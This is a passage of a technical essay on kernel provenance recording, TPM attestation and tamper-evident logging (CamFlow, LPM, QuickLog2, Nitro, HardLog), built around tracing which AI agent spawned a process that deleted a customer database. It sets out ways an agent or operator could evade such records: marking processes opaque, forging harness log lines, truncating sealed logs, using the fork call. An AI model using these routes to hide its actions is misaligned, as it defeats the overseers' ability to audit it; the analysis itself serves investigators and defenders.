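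In 2014, Bates and colleagues planned a different check, in which LPM would compare the kernel's record of how the application had produced its statement with a specification from the developer. They also wrote that a disclosing application falls into the trusted computing base, but in 2015 they put it outside. The earlier description is better for an investigator, because an entry that relies on the harness to report the start of D is only as reliable as the harness. A compromised harness cannot, however, alter what the kernel has already recorded, so the log must keep entries reported by the harness distinguishable from those recorded by the kernel.

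### What recording costs

The advertised overhead of "as little as 2.7%" is the lowest of three results on realistic workloads. The table lists these results and those for three single operations, all measured with Provmon running and without packet signing.

| Test | Unmodified kernel | Provmon |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a process | 380 µs | 401 µs |
| Running a new program | 873 µs | 911 µs |
| Requesting a file's details | 1.57 µs | 2.8 µs |
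| Compiling the Linux kernel | 598 s | 614 s |
| Simulated mail server | 25 s | 27 s |
| Biological sequence searches | 376 s | 390 s |

Bates and colleagues report an overhead of 7.5% for the mail server and 4.8% for the sequence searches, though their printed times for the searches work out to 3.7%. Starting a process takes little extra time, which suits a record of which agent started which.

Compiling the kernel took about ten minutes and produced 3.7 gigabytes of raw entries, which compressed to 450 megabytes. The in-memory graph had about 6.5 million nodes and took up 1.6 gigabytes. The slowest search for an object's ancestors took 21 milliseconds and returned 17,696 of them. Tracing D back to A in a graph of this size would therefore be quick, although the team warned that machines running for long periods would accumulate far larger graphs. Each machine keeps its own log, so losing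 the machine can mean losing the record. The team suggested storing copies on neighbouring machines but did not build this.

### An unmaintained recorder

LPM began as a patch to Red Hat's version of Linux 2.6.32. In a poster, *The Case for Provenance as a First Class Citizen*, Bates, Butler and Moyer said they intended to get it into the mainline kernel, the version from which distributors build their own. The Linux Provenance Modules project (2015) released the Red Hat code and the user-space tools on 12 August, the day before Bates and colleagues presented the LPM paper at the USENIX Security Symposium. The announcement described mainline support as "being finalized", although the paper already listed the mainline patches as available.

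Two years later, Pasquier and colleagues reported that nobody had ported LPM to a newer kernel release, although its developers had wanted to. Two of them had helped build earlier recorders, including Moyer, who had worked on LPM. They wrote that they had struggled to keep up with new kernels and had "ultimately declared the code unmaintainable". The comparison favours their own system, CamFlow, but Moyer was describing code he had worked on.

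By their count, LPM changed 74 existing kernel files and CamFlow changed 9. Much of the difference comes from LPM's second set of hooks, which lets SELinux keep its LSM slot and protect the recorder. Porting LPM to a new kernel means placing more than 170 hooks again and checking that each still follows its LSM counterpart. If kernel developers add an operation with a new LSM hook, LPM will not record that operation until someone adds an LPM hook after the LSM one.

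An operator who wants LPM therefore has to stay on an old kernel or port LPM to a newer one. Researchers keep publishing flaws in old kernels, and any flaw that lets an ordinary program take over the kernel defeats every defence in LPM's design. Attestation would not reveal the problem, because the flawed kernel is the approved one and its measurements would match.

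## CamFlow and the TPM: what attestation can prove about a recorder

Pasquier and colleagues wrote CamFlow to replace recorders like LPM that they could no longer maintain. It puts a whole-system recorder into one kernel module and changes little of the existing kernel. They changed 17 lines of CamFlow's code to move it from Linux 4.4 to 4.9. CamFlow is designed for cloud platforms, where a provider manages the operating system and customers run applications. The provider's kernel records what the applications do and streams the records to analysis programs that the customers supply.

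### Recording from the last hook

CamFlow attaches to the LSM hooks as an ordinary security module. Linux calls the installed modules in a fixed order and stops if one refuses. CamFlow comes last, so it doesn't record an access that SELinux has refused. LPM needed a second set of hooks to get the same result.

The order depends on how the kernel was built. According to the CamFlow website, since Linux 5.1 the builder must add CamFlow to the end of a list of modules. The kernel does not load CamFlow if it is not on the list.

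When B starts D as a separate process, CamFlow adds a "clone" edge between them to the graph. CamFlow also creates a new version of a process or file when information flows into it, so a reader can tell whether B received an instruction before or after it started D. A later version of CamFlow also tracks threads, the separate strands of execution within a process. If a harness runs B and D on different threads, they therefore appear separately in the graph, but two conversations that share a thread still appear as one.

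As in Hi-Fi, the module writes its records to a relay, and a service outside the kernel reads them. The service can save them to a file or send them to another machine through a messaging system. The website's walk-through uses a log file in the machine's temporary directory, which is fine for a demonstration, but anyone with root can alter the file. The website also advises enlarging the relay's buffer and gives a command that reports lost records, which an operator must run to learn of any loss.

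To join the logs of two machines, CamFlow builds an identifier for each packet from header fields that do not normally change in transit, such as the addresses, ports and sequence number. Both machines can compute it, so packets don't need a label like Hi-Fi's, which an attacker could strip. If equipment between the machines rewrites addresses, the identifiers no longer match, and someone has to pair the packets by content, length or timing.

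Recording everything increased the time to copy a process from 110 to 116 microseconds and the time to compile the kernel from 433 to 442 seconds. A simulated mail server took 11% longer.

*Runtime Analysis of Whole-System Provenance* (Pasquier, Han and colleagues, 2018) added CamQuery, which runs small analysis programs on each new edge of the graph. For example, a "confidential" label passes from a file to any process that reads it, and from a process to its children. If the label reaches a network socket, CamQuery raises a warning. The same method could label agent A's process and pass the label to every descendant process, so that D's descent from A would be visible on D itself while it ran. The label check added almost nothing to the overhead of recording, but a query loaded as a kernel module has unrestricted access to kernel memory and so becomes part of the trusted computing base.

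### One privilege to add records, another to choose them

Linux divides the powers of root into capabilities, which an administrator can grant separately. CamFlow reuses two that already existed for auditing.

A program with CAP_AUDIT_WRITE can add its own statements to the graph. CamFlow also has a special file for programs that already keep logs, and each line written to it becomes a node attached to the process that wrote it. If a harness sent its log to this file, "B started D" would appear next to the kernel's record of the harness, without any change to the harness's code.

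A dishonest holder of this privilege could write "C started D" instead. The line would still be attached to the process that wrote it, so an investigator could trace it, and it would not erase any edge the kernel had recorded. But if B, C and D all run inside one harness process, the kernel records no clone edge that could contradict the claim.

CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL is more dangerous because its holder can turn off CamFlow's capture, exclude a kind of edge, or mark a program or running process as opaque, which removes it from the record. Someone who wanted to hide D's origin could exclude clone edges for the whole machine or make only the relevant process opaque, without adding anything false to the graph.

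Honest operators have reason to use the same settings, because whole-system records are bulky. Even a light filter cut the records from one web download by 20%. Pasquier and colleagues warn that a record filtered this way is no longer guaranteed to be complete. The sample configuration on the CamFlow website captures only objects that the administrator names, and it marks the bash shell as opaque. Many agents run commands through bash, so on a machine configured this way, the shell could be missing from the chain between a harness and the program that did the damage.

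### Evidence for "a court of law"

In a short section on hardware in the 2017 CamFlow paper, Pasquier and colleagues write that it is sometimes necessary to vouch for provenance data and the mechanism that captured it, for example when someone presents the data as evidence "in a court of law". If a trusted party does not control the software, they add, the certification has to come from hardware. Their architecture "can support this" with a physical or virtual TPM.

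The CamFlow paper claims compatibility with measurement and attestation, but describes them as "not strictly part of CamFlow" and recommends that cloud providers consider them. Its evaluation covers maintenance, speed and data volume, and does not test a TPM. The paper also assumes that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

*Clouds of Things need Information Flow Control with Hardware Roots of Trust*, by Pasquier, Singh and Bacon, proposed the idea earlier for connected household and medical devices. A company would use a TPM to check that a remote machine was running the expected CamFlow module, messaging software and configuration before sending it any data. Including the configuration was sensible, given what CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL allows. The proposal relies on the cloud provider to protect the hardware, on the grounds that it is bound by contracts, regulation and economic interest. A company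 suspected of falsifying its own logs has an interest in tampering with the hardware instead.

### From power-on to a signed quote

Software cannot write a chosen value into a TPM's register. It can only extend the register, which replaces the old value with a hash of that value joined to a new measurement:

new = H(old ‖ measurement).

The measurement is usually the hash of a piece of software, so the register holds the latest value of a hash chain. Attestation uses the registers in six steps.

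1. **Firmware.** When the machine starts, a small piece of code hashes the next part of the firmware and extends a register with the result before running it. Nothing measures this first piece of code, so the verifier has to trust it.
2. **Boot loader and kernel.** The firmware measures the boot loader, the program that loads the operating system, and the boot loader measures the kernel. Each measures the next before handing over control, so a component cannot prevent its own measurement.
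3. **Programs.** IMA, the Linux feature that LPM also used, hashes programs and libraries as they load, along with files that root reads. It adds each hash to a list and extends a register with it.
4. **Challenge.** A verifier on another machine sends a fresh random number, called a nonce.
5. **Quote.** The TPM signs the nonce together with the register values, using a key that only the TPM can use. The signed statement is a quote. The machine returns it with IMA's list.
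6. **Check.** The verifier checks the signature and the nonce, which rules out an old quote. It then recalculates the register values from the list and looks up every entry in its own list of known-good values.

The verifier also needs to know that the signing key belongs to a real TPM. *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016) describes Keylime, a system that checks this for large numbers of machines. The TPM's manufacturer gives each chip a permanent key and signs that key. Keylime checks the permanent key with the manufacturer, then encrypts a secret so that only a chip holding both the permanent key and the claimed signing key can recover it. Keylime then asks each machine for quotes at regular intervals. It could detect a change in as little as 110 milliseconds.

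### An altered recorder

Suppose a machine loads a boot loader, a kernel and a recorder. Their measurements are 21, 34 and 56, and all go into one register that starts at zero. The table uses the toy hash function from the first section.

| Component | Measurement | Joined to old value | New register value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | 21 | 21 | 441 |
| Kernel | 34 | 44,134 | 966 |
| Recorder | 56 | 96,656 | 815 |

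Now someone replaces the recorder with a version that skips every event involving D. Its measurement is 57, and the register ends at 710.

If the machine sends the verifier the true list of measurements (21, 34, 57), the recalculation gives 710 and matches the quote, but 57 is not on the verifier's list of known-good values. If it sends (21, 34, 56) to claim falsely that it loaded the genuine recorder, the recalculation gives 815, which doesn't match the signed value of 710. The altered recorder can't change the register from 710 to 815 either, because finding a further measurement that would do so is infeasible with a real hash function.

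A real machine records measurements of its components in several registers, and more than one of them covers parts of CamFlow. The module that captures events is part of the kernel, and IMA measures the service that stores them, so a verifier has to check the registers for both the kernel and the service.

### What a valid quote leaves open

A quote describes software as it was when it loaded, so, as with LPM, it misses later changes to the running kernel. Schear and colleagues acknowledge that IMA cannot monitor the state of running programs and point to research systems that inspect a running kernel. They also assume that an attacker wants lasting access and must therefore alter code that a measurement would catch. An agent that only wanted to suppress one spawn record would not need lasting access. In the CamQuery paper, Pasquier and colleagues trust the whole kernel and treat protecting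 it from an attacker who can alter it as a separate problem.

A quote also gives little evidence of what the recorder was set to capture. IMA's usual rules would measure CamFlow's configuration file, because a root service reads it during boot. But a holder of CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL can later change the settings from the command line without changing the file's hash. The CamFlow command-line tool can print a hash of the currently loaded policy, which would expose such a change. An outsider could rely on that hash only if it reached the TPM, and the website presents it just as a quick way to compare two machines. The CamQuery paper notes that a verifier can learn which policies a machine has loaded but still has no way to confirm that the machine enforces them correctly.

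As with LPM, a quote does not prove the integrity of the stored log. It also does not prove that the agents ran on the machine that produced the quote. An operator could run them on a second machine with no recorder and use the first machine to answer the challenges.

### Extending the registers with log entries

Houlihan and Du (2012), in *An Effective Auditing Scheme for Cloud Computing*, proposed protecting the log by extending a TPM register with the hash of each entry. They were concerned about intruders who break in after one periodic check, do their damage and clean the log before the next. They modified Linux's audit system so that whenever a program asks to run another, the kernel hashes the log entry and extends a register with the hash before the new program starts.

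If B runs D's program, the register includes the entry before D can act. D can delete the line, but a verifier who replays the log will then get a different value from the one in the quote. The verifier learns that something is missing, but not its contents. An outside machine collects new entries at each check, so D can destroy only those written since the last check. Houlihan and Du also add a random entry at start-up so an intruder cannot prepare a plausible false log in advance.

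The scheme covers calls that run a new program, but not when a process first copies itself, so a harness that creates D by copying itself, without loading another program, would leave no entry. Like Hi-Fi's write-once storage, the scheme protects only entries made before an attacker takes over the kernel.

In Houlihan and Du's measurements, recording one entry took about 31 million processor ticks, more than twice the 13 million needed to run a command that prints the system's name. They call the overhead very small. The delay would be negligible for an agent that starts a helper every few minutes, but it might be noticeable for a job that runs thousands of short commands.

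*Tamper-Evident Data Provenance* (Bany Taha, 2016), a master's thesis at the University of Waikato, implements a fuller design around Progger, another recorder in the kernel. Of these works, it is the closest to what the CamFlow paper suggested. Progger writes to a buffer. When the buffer fills or a time limit passes, the client machine moves the contents to a file, computes an authentication code and sends both to a server, which later passes older files to a backup machine. One register holds the hash of Progger's code, and IMA measures the log files into another. An administrator can request a quote from any of the machines. In one test, replacing the boot loader changed the registers as expected.

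Some of the thesis's guarantees are weaker than they appear. Records in the buffer are unprotected until they are written to a file. The client machines and the server share the key for the authentication codes, so a code cannot prove to an outsider which of them wrote a log. The design also stores the hashes of Progger and its log-handling program in registers 23 and 16. The standard for PC TPMs lets ordinary software reset these registers without restarting the machine, so an intruder with sufficient rights could restore the expected value while a false recorder ran. Boot measurements are safer because only a restart clears their registers.

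Bany Taha concludes that the logs could serve as evidence in court. The design supports a narrower conclusion, that an administrator who trusts the server could detect many changes made on a client machine. The server's administrator could change both the logs and the codes.

Pasquier and colleagues tried signatures instead in one of CamQuery's sample applications. It hashes each node of the graph together with its edges and the hashes of the nodes those edges lead to, then signs the results with a key held in the kernel. Altering "B started D" would change the hash of every node that depends on it. A verifier can check D's history without checking the rest of the graph.

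The simulated mail server took 127 seconds on an unmodified kernel, 145 with recording alone and 226 with signing. Compiling Linux took 11% longer than on the unmodified kernel. The team judged the scheme "impractical at scale" and left finding a practical one as an open problem. Because the key is in the kernel, an attacker who takes over the kernel may be able to sign a false graph.

### Virtual TPMs and protected virtual machines

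Most cloud customers rent virtual machines, many of which can share one physical TPM. A virtual TPM is software that gives each virtual machine its own registers and keys. The guest's kernel can use it like a physical TPM, but the virtual TPM runs on the provider's side, so the trusted computing base must include the provider's software. A provider that controlled a virtual TPM's keys could sign any register values.

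Schear and colleagues limit this dependence by linking virtual TPMs to physical ones. They call the provider "semitrusted", meaning the organisation is honest but attackers or rogue employees may control some of its machines. They also have to assume the provider has not deliberately installed software to spy on a customer's memory, because Keylime keeps keys there.

Virtual machines create another problem because the provider can save a copy of one and restore it later, which moves the machine back in time. CamQuery's guarantees exclude such systems for this reason. If someone saved the machine just before B started D and restored it afterwards, the local graph would not contain D, and its remaining edges would all be correct. A virtual TPM restored from the same copy would match the graph. Only a record that had left the machine before the restore would show that B had started D.

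A trusted execution environment (TEE) can remove much of the provider's software from the trusted computing base. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and signs a report of what the machine contained at launch. The report has a small field that the guest fills in. If the guest puts a hash of its register values, its public key and the verifier's nonce there, the verifier can connect the processor's signature to the software that loaded later. The report does not by itself identify which program inside the guest filled in the field, so the guest must restrict access to the field.

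The TEE protects the guest from software outside the guest, so it does not protect the recorder if D runs in the same virtual machine and takes over the kernel.

### Attacks on the hardware

Schear and colleagues assume that no attacker physically tampers with the processor, memory or TPM, and note that the TPM standard does not strictly require physical protection. Bany Taha excludes attacks that recover encryption keys from memory after a forced restart. The CamQuery team assumes that the attacker has no physical access.

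In the 2019 TPM-Fail attack, researchers recovered signing keys from Intel's firmware-based TPM and from an STMicroelectronics chip by measuring how long each took to sign. With such a key, an attacker can produce a valid quote for software that never ran. Intel released a firmware update, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected chip.

Three attacks published in autumn 2025, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, together defeated the attestation of TEEs on Intel and AMD processors, using inexpensive devices placed between a server's processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail extracted keys that Intel's system uses to sign attestation reports, which allowed the researchers to forge reports that a verifier would accept. Both companies replied that their products are not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. The people who run a data centre can attach such a device, but an agent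 working through a command line cannot.

### When the operator is the suspect

An operator has easier options than attacking a processor. It can run the agents on an unrecorded machine, set CamFlow to ignore them, or delete records after a successful quote. It may also supply the list of known-good hashes. If outsiders accept that list without examining the software behind each hash, the operator can add the hash of an altered recorder, and quotes from a machine running that recorder will pass.

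Besides controlling the challenge, the outsider therefore needs to choose the known-good values, know which machines run the agents, and collect quotes throughout a run, since a quote taken afterwards describes the machine only as it is then. They also need the records, or the register values that cover them, before the operator has a reason to change anything. Keylime has most of the machinery for collecting quotes, but it is meant to let customers check the machines they rent. In an investigation of the customer, someone else would have to run the verifier.

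CamFlow was originally designed for cloud platforms on which the provider runs the kernel. An AI company that rents such a platform does not control the recorder, so it would need the provider's help or a flaw in the provider's system to falsify the kernel's record of B starting D as a process. The company would still control the harness, and therefore any record of agents that share a process. A company that runs its agents in its own data centre has no outside provider to keep the record.

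## KennyLoggings, QuickLog2 and Nitro: sealing each record as it is made

Hi-Fi, LPM, CamFlow and Linux's own audit system all write their entries to a buffer in the kernel's memory, and a program outside the kernel collects them later. *Logging to the Danger Zone* (Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues, 2020) puts the delay between an event and its arrival in the log at 25 to 250 milliseconds. An intruder who gains root within that time can remove the records of the break-in before they leave the buffer. Write-once disks, remote log servers and cryptographic seals do not prevent this if they protect a record only after it arrives.

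The team demonstrated the problem with a realistic break-in. An intruder entered a machine remotely, used a known flaw to gain root, and then targeted the records. The attack produced 176 log events. The delay also grows with the machine's load, so an intruder has more time on a busy machine.

Hoang, Wu and Yuan write in *Faster Yet Safer* that this attack breaks every earlier secure logging system for Linux. Houlihan and Du's TPM scheme seems to be an exception, because it protects each record of a program start before the new program runs. But it takes several milliseconds per record, too slow for a busy machine that produces thousands of records a second.

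Paccagnella and colleagues built KennyLoggings, a faster defence. When a program makes a system call, the kernel carries out the call, creates the record, attaches a short tag to it and only then puts it in the buffer. The program cannot continue until the kernel has finished. An intruder with root can still delete the record from the buffer, but the deletion can now be detected. The team calls this property synchronous integrity, and it adds about 340 nanoseconds per record.

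### A new key for every record

The tag is a message authentication code, which anyone with the key can produce. An intruder with root can read the kernel's memory and therefore its current key, so KennyLoggings changes the key after each record.

1. When logging starts, the machine and an auditor share a random secret.
2. The kernel derives its first key from the secret and erases the secret from its own memory.
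3. For each record, the kernel computes a tag with the current key.
4. It then puts the key through a one-way function to get the next key, and erases the old one.
5. The auditor, who kept the secret, later derives the same keys in the same order and recomputes the tags.

This gives the log forward security, which means that someone who steals the current key cannot forge records sealed with earlier ones. Hoang and colleagues trace the method to a design by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee that changed the key once per time interval. In that design, an intruder who gains root before the interval ends can steal the key that sealed the records of the break-in and use it to forge them. KennyLoggings avoids this by using each key only once.

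The seals can be trusted only if the kernel actually erases old keys. A compiler may remove an instruction that overwrites a used key with zeros, because the program never reads those zeros. QuickLog2, which Hoang and colleagues built to improve on KennyLoggings, writes each new key over the old one. The kernel needs the new key, so the compiler has no reason to remove that instruction.

### Four sealed records

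The toy function from the first section can also produce tags if the key replaces the previous chain value. The next key is the remainder when the square of the current key is divided by 997. The starting key is 345, and the deletion has the code 40. The last column shows the last three digits of the sum of the tags so far.

| Record | Code | Key | Tag | Running tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A started B | 12 | 345 | 130 | 130 |
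| A started C | 13 | 382 | 250 | 380 |
| B started D | 24 | 362 | 554 | 934 |
| D deleted the customer database | 40 | 437 | 432 | 366 |

After the fourth record, the kernel's key is 542. If D gains root at this point and reads the key, D can add a fifth record, "C started D" (code 34), with the tag 287. The auditor will compute the same tag and accept the record.

D cannot put the same lie in the third line. The correct tag for "C started D" there is 315, and computing it requires the key 362, which the kernel has erased. D would have to work backward from 542 to 362, which is easy with this toy function but infeasible with a real one.

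The seal therefore protects only records made before the break-in. In this example, an investigator would find two parents recorded for D, both with valid tags, and would need to know when D gained root to decide between them.

### Cutting off the end

KennyLoggings stores each tag next to its record. D can delete the third and fourth lines together with their tags. The two remaining lines will still pass the check, and the log will seem to end before D existed.

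The trick works only until the kernel seals another record. The kernel's next tag will come from key 542, but an auditor who sees a log of two records expects it to come from 362. D doesn't have 362 and cannot fix the mismatch. According to Hoang and colleagues, the KennyLoggings team suggests that an administrator ask the machine to seal a known message immediately before each audit.

QuickLog2 removes the need for this request by keeping only the running tag. If D deletes the last two lines, D must present the running tag 380, but the kernel's memory holds 366. To get from 366 to 380, D would have to subtract 554 and 432, and D cannot compute either number without an erased key. The real system combines tags with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation, instead of addition. Earlier designs could not do this safely, because an intruder could have swapped two records sealed with the same key without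 changing the total.

The running tag also saves space and time. KennyLoggings adds 19 bytes to each record, about 5% of a typical log. Sealing a 256-byte record took 362 nanoseconds with KennyLoggings and 205 with QuickLog2. However, one altered record makes the running tag wrong, and the auditor cannot tell which record was altered.

*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) introduced Nitro, which keeps a running tag in memory and occasionally saves a copy with the log. An unencrypted copy would bring back the original problem. Suppose Nitro saved 380 after the second record. D could delete the last two lines and replace the final tag, 366, with 380. The auditor would add 130 and 250, get 380 and find nothing wrong.

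Nitro therefore encrypts each saved copy by combining it with a mask, a number derived from the same secret state as the keys. If the copy is 380 and the mask is 615, Nitro stores their sum, 995. The kernel erases the state that produced the mask, so D cannot recover 380, but the auditor can recompute the mask from the starting secret.

The saved copies also help the auditor locate a change. If D rewrites the third line, the final tag no longer matches, but the auditor still computes 995 for the first two lines, which matches the saved copy, and so knows they are intact. The more often Nitro saves a tag, the more precisely the auditor can locate the change.

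In all three designs, an intruder with root can still delete the log. The auditor would learn that someone had tampered with it, but not that B started D. Zhao and colleagues concede that recovering intact records is mainly useful when the machine also sends its log to storage that nobody can rewrite.

### The forward-authenticity game

Zhao and colleagues use a game between an attacker and an honest referee, a common way to define security in cryptography, to state what a sealed log should guarantee after a break-in.

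1. The attacker chooses the records *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ. In practice the kernel writes them, so this choice only makes the attacker stronger.
2. The referee picks a random starting state and key and seals the records. This produces a final running tag *T* and an encrypted tag after every record, *X*₁, …, *X*ₙ.
3. The attacker receives *T*, all the encrypted tags, and the kernel's current state and key.
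4. The attacker submits a log *M*′₁, …, *M*′ₘ and a tag *T*′.
5. The referee, acting as the auditor, uses the starting state and key to compute the correct tag *V* for the submitted log.

The attacker wins if both of these conditions hold:

- *m* < *n*, or (*M*′₁, …, *M*′ₙ) ≠ (*M*₁, …, *M*ₙ);
- *T*′ = *V*.

To win, the attacker must remove or change something recorded before the break-in and still pass the audit. Adding a false fifth record to the example does not count, because no design of this kind can prevent it. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning.

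The attacker's advantage against KennyLoggings is 1. The attacker picks any *m* smaller than *n*, submits the first *m* records unchanged and copies the tag stored in the clear after record *m*. This result is slightly unfair to KennyLoggings, because the game has no step in which an administrator asks for a known message.

For Nitro, Zhao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the advantage:

advantage ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + 2^−τ

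Here ε₁ is the chance of breaking the function that derives the keys, ε₂ is the chance of breaking the function that computes the tags, and τ is the tag length in bits. Nitro uses 64-bit tags, so the chance of guessing one is about 1 in 18 quintillion. Nitro also keeps a separate key and running tag for each processor core, which multiplies the limit by the number of cores. This makes no practical difference on the team's 36-core machine.

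The team tested the proof in practice by running two kinds of attack 20 times each. One was an adapted version of the 2020 attack, with the log cut off at a random point, and the other used recorded events from a browser back door. Nitro detected the tampering every time and correctly identified the intact records. In these tests, Nitro saved an encrypted tag after every record. If it saved tags only occasionally, an auditor would locate a change less precisely.

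### Keys in memory

Before a break-in, the weak point is the secrets the kernel currently holds. All three teams assume that an intruder without root cannot read them, although attacks such as Meltdown have let ordinary programs read kernel memory. Such an attack is harder when the kernel holds less secret material and keeps it in memory for less time.

To save time when sealing, KennyLoggings prepares 200,000 keys in advance, which take up about 3.2 megabytes. A key may therefore sit in memory for a long time before the kernel uses it, and anyone who reads it can derive every later key. Nitro holds about 1.2 kilobytes of key data on a 36-core machine, compared with 48 bytes for QuickLog2. Nitro uses separate keys for each core, so cores can seal their own records without waiting for each other.

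### Speed and lost records

Published measurements of QuickLog2's overhead differ widely. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, QuickLog2 slowed three web servers and a database by 4.4% to 5.9%, and KennyLoggings slowed them by 8.8% to 10.7%. Zhao and colleagues report that QuickLog2 added 15.9% to 895% to the processor time of their test programs. Hoang and colleagues timed requests that arrived one after another and produced roughly 3,000 to 11,000 records a second, whereas Zhao and colleagues also counted the logger's own processor time and ran tests meant to overload it.

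Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro had much lower logging overhead than existing systems that protect their logs. The overhead was 10 to 25 times lower under stress and 2 to 10 times lower on realistic workloads such as web servers and file compression. It was also similar to or lower than that of eAudit, a fast recorder that does not seal its records.

The difference in lost records matters more to an investigator. The table gives the share of records lost in four of the seven stress tests, each with 16 threads.

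| Test | QuickLog2 | eAudit with Nitro's seal | eAudit | Nitro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that runs a short command repeatedly | 90.0% | 29.6% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulated mail server | 93.9% | 35.7% | 1.9% | 0.4% |
| Continuous reading and writing | 98.0% | 52.1% | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Compiling the Linux kernel | 30.9% | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Across all seven tests, QuickLog2 lost between 31% and 98% of its records and Nitro lost between 0% and 2.2%. Zhao and colleagues attribute QuickLog2's losses to its reliance on Linux's audit system, which discards records under load. They did not test KennyLoggings because Hoang and colleagues had already found it slower than QuickLog2. KennyLoggings uses the same audit system, so it may well lose records too, though not necessarily at the same rate.

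Much of Nitro's result comes from engineering, since eAudit lost up to half its records when the same cryptographic method was added to it. Nitro shrinks each record to about 24 bytes in the mail server test, compared with 850 for Linux's audit service. It also keeps sealed records in memory for longer, so it moves data out of the kernel less often. This delay is acceptable because, once records are sealed, security no longer depends on getting them out of the kernel quickly.

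If the kernel drops "B started D" before sealing it, the rest of the log passes the audit and the loss goes undetected. If the kernel adds the record to the running tag and a buffer overflow then loses it, the audit fails as if someone had tampered with the log. Nitro seals each record before sending it through its buffers, so some of its few losses could cause this kind of false alarm. An intruder could also overload the buffer deliberately.

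### Which process starts Nitro records

KennyLoggings and QuickLog2 change the kernel's source code, so an operator has to rebuild the kernel to use them, the kind of maintenance burden that ended LPM. Nitro is a set of small programs that Linux checks and loads into a running kernel through a feature called eBPF. Large kernel changes may still require updates to Nitro.

Nitro records 68 system calls, including clone and clone3, which copy a process, and execve, which replaces a process's program. When B starts D as a separate process, Nitro would normally seal one record of the copy and another of the new program. The published list does not include the older fork call, which many Linux systems still accept. The omission rarely matters because most programs use clone even when their source code calls "fork", but a program that deliberately used the old call could apparently copy itself without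 leaving a record of the copy.

Nitro records system calls, so it has the weaknesses that led Hi-Fi's developers to use security hooks instead. Its seal may therefore protect an incomplete or false record.

A variant called Nitro-R reduces log volume by dropping repeated records before sealing. It treats two records as duplicates if the same process makes the same call with the same arguments within one second. In tests it removed 88% of redundant records under stress and 50% on realistic workloads. The team found that it kept the same causal relationships as a central log.

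Even so, the rule is risky for spawn records. If B starts D and E within a second, the two calls that copy B may have identical arguments. According to the published algorithm, Nitro-R would then keep only the first. Zhao and colleagues recommend the ordinary version when log integrity matters more than speed.

Because each core has its own running tag, the tags fix the order of records only within a core. If B started D on one core and D deleted the database on another, only the timestamps show which happened first, so the recorded order depends on the cores' clocks agreeing.

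### Sealing a harness's log

A harness could use the same method for agents that share its process, where the kernel has no process start to record. It would have to seal the record "B started D" before giving D any instructions. If D later read the current key from the harness's memory, it could forge new records but not change that one. This would be better than a plain file that D can edit, provided the auditor kept the starting secret out of D's reach.

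### Who holds the starting secret

All three designs rely on the kernel working correctly until the attacker breaks in. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the kernel can seal the records of an attack before the attack succeeds, and that the auditor's machine is trustworthy.

These assumptions suit a company defending itself against an intruder, but not an investigation of the company, because anyone who holds the starting secret can derive every key that the machine has ever used. In the example, an operator who kept 345 could compute 382 and 362, change the third line to "C started D", give it the correct tag of 315 and adjust the running tag to match. The result would be what an honest kernel would have produced if C had started D.

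Even if an outside auditor holds the secret, the operator could obtain it, because the secret passes through a machine that the operator controls, and an altered kernel could save a copy. In QuickLog2, the machine generates the secret when it starts and shares it with the auditor, while in Nitro, the auditor generates it and places it in the machine's memory. The auditor could require a TPM quote before handing over the secret, but that adds the TPM and the other components behind the quote to the trusted computing base.

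SealFS, a file system by Guardiola-Múzquiz and Soriano-Salvador, uses a long supply of keys generated in advance instead of deriving each key from the last. An auditor checks the log with a copy of those keys, so whoever holds the copy can also forge the log.

A shared secret also makes the seal weak evidence in court. As with the shared-key codes in Bany Taha's design, either the auditor or the operator could have produced the tags, so the court would have to decide on other grounds which of them to believe.

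Digital signatures would take away the auditor's ability to forge the log. The auditor, the court and an opposing expert could all check it with a public key, which cannot be used to sign records. In a forward-secure signature scheme, the public key stays the same while the signer's private key changes over time. But an operator who had kept a copy of the first private key could still rewrite the whole log. To prevent that, the key would have to come from hardware that never releases it, or outsiders would have to receive signed values before the operator had a reason to change the log.

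Signatures are also slow. Hoang and colleagues write that public-key designs are ruled out by the need to seal records inside the kernel, and CamQuery's experiment with signing the provenance graph supports this. An operator could instead seal each record with a code computed from a secret key and sign the latest hash-chain value once a second. Outsiders could then check the log up to the last signature. For later records, including those of a break-in half a second afterwards, they would still have to rely on whoever held the secret key.

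## HardLog, NoDrop and Venus: getting every record stored

A seal can reveal that someone deleted the line "B started D", but it cannot restore the line. An ordinary crash can also make the audit fail, because the newest records and tags exist only in memory and are lost. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) gives both problems as reasons to move records out of the machine's reach. A busy recorder can still drop records before it seals or sends them.

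### A log device outside the kernel's reach

The safest recorder would send each record to protected storage before letting the recorded event proceed. Ahmad and colleagues found that sending one 512-byte block to a drive over USB 3.0 took about 90 microseconds, while sending 2,000 blocks together took about 2 microseconds per block. A busy machine can produce hundreds of thousands of records a second, so waiting for each one would slow it severely. Recorders therefore send records in batches, and an intruder who takes over the kernel can alter any records still waiting to be sent.

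HardLog keeps its log on a separate device with its own processor, memory and drive. The prototype was a development board and a solid-state drive that cost $120 together, attached to the monitored machine by USB. The kernel sends records straight to the device, so unlike in Hi-Fi, there is no handler program for D to stop or replace. The device writes each record at a position given by an increasing index. It deletes records or resets the index only when the system administrator asks over an encrypted connection.

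Write-once drives also prevent changes, but someone has to replace them by hand when they fill up. To read one remotely, an administrator must trust the monitored machine to pass on its contents correctly. HardLog's device authenticates its connection to the administrator with its own key, so a compromised machine can stop the log from reaching the administrator but cannot forge it.

### The calls that wait

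HardLog makes the machine wait only for system calls that attackers commonly use to take control. Ahmad and colleagues put 11 calls on this critical list. Six of them copy a process, run a program or trace another process, and five change permissions or user and group IDs. Suppose B starts D as a separate process:

1. B asks the kernel to copy it. The kernel writes a record to a buffer in its memory and finds the call on the critical list.
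2. The kernel sends the device everything in the buffer, including the new record.
3. The device copies the records into its own memory and confirms that it has them.
4. The kernel makes the copy.
5. The copy asks to run D's program. This call is also critical, so the kernel sends a second record and waits again.

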